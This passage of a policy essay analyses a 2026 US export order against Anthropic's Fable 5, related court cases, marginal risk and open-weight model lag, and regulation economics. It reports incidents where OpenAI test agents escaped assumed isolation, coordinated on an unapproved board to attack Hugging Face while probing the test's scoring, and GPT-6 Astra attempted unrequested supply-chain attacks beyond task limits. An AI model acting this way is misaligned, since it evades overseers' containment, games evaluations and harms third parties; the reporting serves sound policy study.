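The law is therefore clearest about the people it made the least sense to exclude. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He thinks that in the longer run it would also make it very difficult for American companies to recruit the foreign talent their lead depends on.

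Rozenshtein judged that the order had a "facially plausible" legal framework, but this supports Commerce less than is sometimes assumed. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer which law Lutnick was using. He also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. His view differs from Harvard Law Review's more in tone than in substance.

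### Earlier rulings on cloud software and the Remote Access Security Act

Commerce's older position, which BIS set out in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, was that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider didn't hand over technology or source code. Mayer Brown says in its Mondaq briefing that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which remained on the BIS website in June. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Commerce considered requiring licences for rented computing power in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers decided that it lacked the authority.

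An agency may change how it interprets its rules, but courts usually expect it to acknowledge the change and explain it, particularly when businesses have planned around the old reading. Lutnick did neither in his letter, as far as the published text and legal commentary show.

The House has also acted as though BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items that export law already covers. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed new authority. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power they believe an agency already has, and a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an older statute means. Even if the bill became law, to defend the June order Commerce would still have to show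 that Fable 5 was a controlled item.

The chip rule of November 2026 made part of this argument less certain. Fedasiuk calls it a major departure that asserts the authority the department's lawyers once denied, and says the executive branch has done by itself what many members of Congress had contemplated in the bill. The text of the rule is narrower. National Law Review explains that it doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre inside the United States, because those chips never left the country. Commerce was therefore still controlling the export of a physical object, and considering who would use it. Fable 5 involved no such shipment, so the rule gives little support to the theory behind the June letter.

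The Commerce Department tends to change the law by reinterpreting existing rules. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims that its 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" based in China has always covered chips that such a company mainly uses remotely. According to Holland & Knight, BIS has told businesses that understood the rule differently to report their own violations. Critics of presidential regulation object that a company can follow a rule as it is generally understood and learn years later that it broke the law.

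### The government's best replies

Commerce could argue that remote access can transfer some of a model's abilities, because distillation lets a rival copy them from the model's answers without obtaining the weights. Anthropic would find it hard to deny this, since it has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing it to Claude.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and with difficulty work backwards from object code to the source, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of recovering the source doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one.

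The comparison is imperfect because the exclusion for object code is written into the regulation, while there is not yet a rule on model answers, and because distillation may well become cheaper than reverse engineering. But distillation needs bulk access, so a limit on how many questions one customer may send would address it better than a ban on every foreign user. Distillation also wasn't the danger officials described in June. They cited a jailbreak, and courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time.

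Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which is that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. If export law covers a piece of software for attacking computer networks, instructions for building or using that software may count as technology too. A foreign user who asks for such instructions and gets them has plainly received something, which resolves the difficulty about "release". The theory also addresses the source of the danger, which is what the model tells people rather than where its weights are stored.

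However, it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with any controlled item. Rozenshtein says that to justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to defend the ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagree about that factual claim. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter identified no individual answers and no controlled items they might help someone build. The Review also argues that an answer the model has not yet produced offers only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

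Mayer Brown's Mondaq briefing allows for a charitable reading, that Commerce may have been trying to control the models' offensive abilities and not claiming jurisdiction over AI models generally. If so, Commerce could strengthen its claim by identifying the technical features that concerned it and then publishing a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Every developer would then know which features were controlled. That would remove much of the objection about secrecy, but it would still be unclear whether remote access is an export.

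The Treasury might have acted instead. It runs sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA protects "informational materials" from control, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review also considered an older emergency order on foreign threats to American communications technology, and found it a poor fit because it was designed for imports. On this analysis, several statutes gave the government parts of the power it wanted, but none clearly gave it all of that power.

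### A letter without interagency review

When a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the application. The June order skipped this step because it was an is-informed letter. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that such letters don't need those departments' sign-off, according to S&P Global.

Commerce needed no outside agreement to require a licence for serving any bank, hospital or student outside the country, yet officials from several departments could have examined an application from Anthropic to serve one bank in London. A faster procedure makes sense when Commerce wants to stop one suspicious shipment, because a mistake would do little harm and the goods may be gone by morning. It is harder to defend when Commerce uses it to switch off a product with customers around the world.

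Several committee members disliked the practice. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than through transparent rules that apply to everyone. Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, and pointed to the June executive order as the framework for now.

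Kessler may well be right that the law required no wider review. His testimony still supports the case for a statute, because it confirms that one department could take this step alone.

### The Legion lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The American company makes software for litigation lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the complaint, which described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a small company can't regain the ground it loses while a leading model is unavailable. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

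Legion asked the court to cancel the directive. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises its complaint as arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. Legion also argued that access to a cloud model is not a release. Its Canadian developers made the suit a useful test case. The government could have blamed Anthropic for Americans' loss of access, since the order didn't cover them, but the government had deliberately excluded foreigners, and few people would suspect a legal software team in Canada of working for Chinese military intelligence.

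The court never ruled on any of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. Anthropic was conciliatory throughout, and when Legion sued, its spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly. A developer that hopes to get its product back within days has good reason to negotiate, and if it succeeds, its customers have little left to sue over. The same could happen after the next order, so the legality of this kind of control may stay undecided for long.

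### The supply-chain-risk cases

Anthropic did go to court over its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, and those cases suggest how judges might treat the June order. The company had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. After it refused to drop its limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

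Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) reports that she made her injunction permanent.

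On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The court considered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. By two votes to one, the judges held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the court asked what a supplier does to a product's function.

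The majority had some evidence for its concern. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might fail to engage when needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

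Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the majority as requiring a contractor to agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress passed the law to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

The two rulings don't contradict each other on what the statutes mean, because the statutes use different words. They are harder to reconcile on retaliation, where one court saw punishment for speech and the other a failed negotiation. The exclusion under FASCSA remains in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).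 The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to predict from.

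Legion had sued in the district court whose decisions go to the same appeals court. The September ruling suggests that Commerce would have had a better chance there than many of the order's critics assumed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and would resolve unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court read "manipulate" broadly, so it might also read "release" broadly.

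Some differences would help a challenger. FASCSA governs what the government buys, whereas the June order controlled what foreigners everywhere could use. BIS had also already published a narrow reading of "release", which would make it harder to claim that the word was unclear.

The September ruling also suggests that a statute alone may not be enough of a check on the government. FASCSA already contained many of the limits that supporters of a statute ask for. Hegseth had to formally find that there was a significant risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and Anthropic could challenge the decision in court. Anthropic still lost, because the definition of risk was broad and the judges deferred to the government. An AI statute with a vague test of danger could produce the same outcome, so its definitions would matter at least as much as its procedures.

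### Whether model weights are speech

A separate free speech argument, unlike the retaliation claim about Anthropic's public statements, concerns the models themselves. If publishing weights is expression, a law that requires a licence first is a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. American courts are deeply suspicious of such rules.

The argument that weights are speech fits open-weight models best, because other researchers can study the weights and build on them, much as they would with a published method. Opponents reply that almost nobody reads weights for what they express. People download them to make a computer do something, and the government may regulate a tool because of what it does. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing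 regime for weights should include First Amendment protections. Even people who doubt that weights are speech have reason to support these protections, because a court could strike down a licensing law that lacks them.

Anthropic didn't publish Fable 5's weights, so a free speech claim would rest on the model's answers or on customers' freedom to receive them. Legion argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which IEEPA protects. Harvard Law Review considers that claim arguable, but the export regulations Lutnick relied on don't contain the same protection. Their nearest equivalent is an exception for widely disseminated software, which Harvard Law Review thinks might have allowed Anthropic to avoid the order.

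That exception seems to fit open-weight models better, because Anthropic had given wide access to Fable 5 without releasing the software itself. If courts agreed, export law would restrict a closed model, which its developer can switch off, more tightly than an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. A legislator worried about irreversible harm would want the tighter restrictions on open-weight models.

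The Supreme Court set rules for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required state film censors to decide quickly and to go to a judge themselves if they wanted to stop a film. A law on model weights could copy this by giving the government a fixed number of days to test a model and then requiring the government to prove the danger in court. The developer would have to withhold the weights in the meantime.

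## How much risk a control removes when similar models remain available

A control on one model prevents only the harm that people couldn't cause with something else. If a criminal who loses access to Fable 5 can do the same damage with another model, the control burdens Fable 5's lawful users without protecting anyone. Much of the dispute over the June order is about this marginal risk. Anthropic said the jailbreak enabled nothing that weaker models couldn't already do, while officials worried about the abilities the jailbreak had not yet unlocked.

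### A simple formula

The harm that a control averts depends on three quantities:

harm averted = fall in the yearly probability of harm × damage if the harm occurs × years before a substitute appears

A substitute is another model that would serve a wrongdoer equally well, so the last quantity is close to the capability lag.

In a hypothetical example, a new model creates a 3% chance each year of a cyberattack that would cause $50 billion in damage, and a control would lower that chance to 1%. The control would avert $1 billion of expected damage a year. That adds up to $2 billion if no comparable model appears for two years, but only about $330 million if an open-weight model catches up in four months. A $500 million control would be worth having only in the first case, even though the model is equally dangerous in both.

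A control also can't avert harm after it ends. The June order lasted 18 days, so under the same invented figures it would have averted about $50 million in harm, however long the lag. To justify the order, a defender would probably have to count what the government obtained in the talks, such as Anthropic's new classifier and its promise of earlier access for government testers.

The formula understates the value of a control because it leaves out two things. Substitutes usually arrive gradually, and the first ones are less reliable than the original. Defenders can also use the lag to repair their systems, so the substitute does less damage when it arrives.

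Nobody can measure the first two quantities well, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a yearly probability. But researchers can test what models can do and measure how soon other models catch up.

### Simulated attacks on a corporate network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

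A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, more than the 1 in 10 that Cody had cited.

These results show that a developer's lead at the frontier can be brief. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and 16 days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview's first score on this test. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, whereas OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5.

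The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-run company. AISI gave the models network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it was inside their networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against strong defences. Irregular, a security firm that tests models before release, addressed part of this limitation in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It used current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, and reported a sharp increase in capability.

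AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind, about a third as long. A lag of a few months can therefore mean a large, though temporary, difference in ability.

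### Incidents that needed no attacker

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July is the clearest evidence from outside a simulation. METR, a research non-profit, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cyber test and believed it had isolated them from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

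In September, AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release that month. AISI tested a pre-release version in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI had not asked Astra to do this, and the targets were outside the task. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra still took such actions in a minority of cases when the task stated its limits explicitly.

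OpenAI claims that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in the simulation behind this claim, which covered 54,218 tasks, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be right, because OpenAI's simulation covered many tasks and AISI's test covered one kind of attack. Some of the rise in AISI's figures may also come from skill, since a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail. Socket, which sells software security, accepts that Astra behaved better in OpenAI's tests but doubts that it will stay within its limits everywhere.

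Marginal risk works differently for accidents like these. An attacker who loses one model switches to another, but preventing an accident at one laboratory doesn't make one more likely elsewhere. If five laboratories each had a 1% yearly chance of a serious escape (another invented figure), eliminating that risk at one of them through better containment would lower the combined chance from about 5% to about 4%, even if the other four changed nothing. "Other companies have models like this" is therefore a poor objection to rules on containment and monitoring inside a laboratory. The objection is somewhat stronger after release, because customers who can't get Astra may use another model with similar faults.

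A ban on foreign customers does nothing about accidents of this kind. OpenAI's response addressed the problem more directly. The company says it did not restart its paused training run until 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

The cyber tests measure what a model can do but not how much it adds to what people could do without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google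 and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the participants with AI became less convinced over the weeks that the AI was helping them.

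This is good evidence that AI models in 2025 could not turn a beginner into a capable virologist, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

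For a large enough disaster, even a factor of 1.4 would matter. If a deliberate pandemic had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year without AI and would cause $10 trillion in damage, raising that chance by a factor of 1.4 would add $4 billion of expected damage a year. The probability and the damage are invented, and applying a result from laboratory tasks to pandemics is a large extrapolation. The trial supplied materials and equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain, and it tested beginners, not trained biologists who could spot a model's mistakes.

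Models have also improved since the trial. The newest OpenAI model in it was GPT-5, which participants received partway through. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5, released eight months later, scores 158. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at advising on how to fix failed experiments. But models were already strong on such tests before the trial, and participants who used them still gained little. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate and against relying on written tests to predict what people can do in a laboratory.

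An official deciding on a control in 2026 therefore had direct evidence about marginal risk in biology, but only for older models. The evidence in cybersecurity was recent but mostly concerned capability rather than marginal risk. The June order rested on cyber concerns, so the biology trial neither supports nor undermines it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the capability lag in 2026 ran from two months to eight.

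In May, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch's index to compare the best open-weight model on each day since January with the history of closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with older closed models on cyber tasks alone. It found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. CAISI published separate studies of the same two models.

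| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models, on an index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, on cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, across five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
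| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, on cyber tasks | About 4 months |

The choice of tests explains the largest difference. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its report, whereas CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results and included private tests. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, even unintentionally, so private tests tend to show a longer lag. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to DeepSeek V4 Pro's general ability, although CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead in AI.

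The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Edwards and Emberson count an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better after allowing for statistical error. When they instead require the open-weight model to have the higher score, the estimate rises from four months to six. The lag also varies by subject, so a single average could mislead an official who is worried about one capability. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general, while the lag on a test of furniture assembly in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was about seven months.

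Edwards and Emberson note that laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, so the true gap is probably wider than the published one. This matters less for a control on access, because attackers can't use unreleased models.

All these estimates measure how old a closed model was when an open-weight model matched it, but an official needs to know how long the newest model will stay ahead. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

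The first evidence on that came from Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. By that measure it was about three months behind Mythos Preview, the first model to finish. But on average it reached only step 17, roughly level with Opus 4.6, a model five months older, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. So by July an open-weight model could do some of what had alarmed governments in April, but not the most dangerous part.

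The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at this. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from American models, as critics allege, the model presumably learned least where those models refuse to answer. This is speculative, but if true, a closed model's safeguards also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills to models trained on its answers.

The agencies tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary criminal in July, Kimi K3 may therefore already have been a better tool than a stronger American model that would probably block him. Kimi K3's availability reduces the marginal risk of Fable 5 as long as Fable 5's safeguards work, but not that of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

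### From "other models can do this" to "the control is pointless"

Critics of the June order often infer the second of these claims from the first. That inference is sound only if the government can't also control the other models.

When attackers can use either of two equally good models, controls prevent the harm only if they cover both. An official who assessed each control separately would reject both as pointless, although together they would work. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, but it was a closed model from another American company, so the Commerce Department could have controlled it too. The overlap between the models shows that the order was too narrow to reduce this danger much, but it could support controls on both models as easily as controls on neither. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion when it asked for strong regulation "applied equally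 across frontier model developers."

A critic who wants fewer controls needs a further premise, such as that controls cannot reach some substitutes. This is true of models whose weights have been published. Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a company that had published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If anyone can already download weights that provide a capability, a control on closed models does little to keep that capability from attackers.

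The other premise is that covering every comparable model would cost too much. The earlier invented example, where the control averted $1 billion of damage a year, can be used with the formula to compare narrow and wide coverage. A control on one company's model might last 16 days before a rival matched the model, averting about $44 million. A control on all the leading closed models would last until an open-weight model caught up. If that took four to seven months, the control would avert between about $330 million and $580 million. Wider coverage averts far more harm, but it burdens the customers of every leading developer, and published weights still end the benefit within a year.

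The quality of the substitute also matters. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds six or seven times. Attackers can make up for some of this by trying again, because open-weight models are cheap to run. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so the price of one Opus attempt would buy roughly 70 with DeepSeek. But trying again doesn't help if a model always fails at the same step, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulation than an American model seven months older.

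Even a short lag before a similar open-weight model arrives is valuable if defenders use it to prepare, as AISI hopes. The benefit can outlast the lag, because flaws fixed in that time stay fixed. But the time is wasted if a control shuts out a bank's security team along with criminals, or if a staged release gives defenders early access and they don't act on what they find.

### What controls can do once weights are public

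A developer that publishes weights gives up the controls it would have over a closed model. Before publishing, it can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI says people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task in AISI's tests, the testers asked again.

Kimi K3 shows how little a government can do to stop the release of a foreign model. The British and American agencies published their assessment on 23 July, after Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights by the 27th. The agencies found that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but neither government had authority over a Chinese developer. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed. Recalling a popular open-weight model would be hopeless. The National Law Review reports that downloads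 of Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is before developers publish a model's weights, when their government could require them to submit the model for testing. The argument from irreversible harm supports controls best at this point. But the most capable open-weight models that AISI and CAISI tested in 2026 came from China. An American rule would not cover them, and it could leave people who need open weights with only Chinese models.

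Such a rule would also disadvantage people who do nothing wrong. AISI says open weights let an organisation keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work, and rely on it without fear that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

Governments can also restrict access to chips, which developers need to train large models and users need to run them. According to the National Law Review, a Commerce rule of January 2026 on exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China required cloud companies to promise not to transfer model weights trained on those chips. This condition applies before the weights are released, but its effect depends on Commerce's ability to detect a broken promise, and it doesn't cover models trained on other hardware. Chip controls might also lengthen the capability lag by slowing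 Chinese developers down. The lag in cyber capability shortened between 2025 and mid-2026 while such controls were in force, though it might have shortened faster without them.

The control on weights in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was less suited to this problem. It covered the weights of advanced closed models but not published weights. The National Law Review notes that it reached some models trained abroad in facilities built around American chips. A developer could therefore have escaped the control by publishing its model's weights, which is irreversible.

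After a model is published, governments can act only on what people do with it. They can prosecute people who break into computers. They can also ask hosting companies to remove a dangerous model, which makes it harder to find but doesn't delete private copies. And they can help likely victims protect themselves. AISI points companies to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends regular security updates, strict limits on who can log in to what, and AI tools for defence. These measures protect a hospital equally well whether the attacker uses Fable 5, Kimi K3 or no AI.

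## Whether intervention slows, redirects or relocates AI development

Companies usually build less of a product when a rule makes it more expensive to build. The size of this effect depends on the rule, and economists have measured it mostly in industries very unlike frontier AI. Two studies are still useful because they cover rules that resemble AI rules in some respects. French labour law becomes stricter above a size threshold, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to digital products wherever their developers are.

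### French companies just below 50 workers

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to measure how regulation affects innovation, which they counted in patents. Comparing whole countries would have been less reliable, because countries with strict labour laws also differ in many other ways.

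The researchers followed 182,347 companies between 1994 and 2007, all of which had 10 to 100 workers when they entered the data. Larger companies were generally more likely to have a patent. But the share with a patent dipped just below 50 workers, and above 50 it rose more slowly with size. The researchers found no such flattening in data from Britain or the United States, where labour law doesn't tighten sharply at that size.

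A second test examined how patenting by about 20,600 exporting manufacturers changed when foreign demand for their products rose. A 10% larger market normally led to about 1.1% more patents two years later. Companies with 45 to 49 workers didn't respond this way, apparently because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole economy to these results. They estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and lower total innovation by about 5.7%, enough to reduce annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Innovation falls by more than the tax because of how research costs rise. In the model, a company's rate of innovation follows the rule

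innovation rate ∝ profit^(1/(η − 1))

where η measures how steeply research costs rise as a company tries to innovate faster. If η is 1.5, for example, the exponent is 2, and a 2.6% cut in profit lowers a company's innovation by about 5.1%. Most of the estimated loss comes from companies innovating less in this way. The rest comes from fewer companies entering the market or growing large.

These percentages can't be applied directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. The study left out the largest French companies, and the average company in it had 29 workers. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in AI, where many of the most important advances appear in new models. A French company gives up little by staying at 49 workers, but a laboratory that stays behind the frontier may lose most of its customers, so it will accept a much heavier burden before it stops growing.

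Not every labour rule reduces innovation. Acharya and co-authors, cited by Aghion and colleagues, found that stronger protection against dismissal increased it, perhaps because employees put more into new ideas when their employer can't use the threat of dismissal against them. But innovation also rose when Spain relaxed a rule that, much like the French one, depended on company size.

### Mobile apps after the GDPR

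The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricted what app developers could do with personal data and allowed fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

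Nobody can reliably predict which apps will become popular, so if developers launch fewer apps, fewer will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps did. From these results, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

It is hard to know how much of this the GDPR caused. The usual method is to compare affected products with unaffected ones, but the law covers anyone who processes the data of people in the EU, so developers elsewhere may have been affected too. Developers based in the EU lost 42.1% of their apps within a year, while losses in six countries outside it, including India, Japan and Israel, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues took this to mean that the law had affected the whole world, but the losses would look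 the same if something other than the GDPR had caused them.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that Google's removal of outdated apps, rather than the GDPR, may explain the fall in the number of apps on its Play Store. Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017, and in 2018 it began removing outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had driven out a third of all apps.

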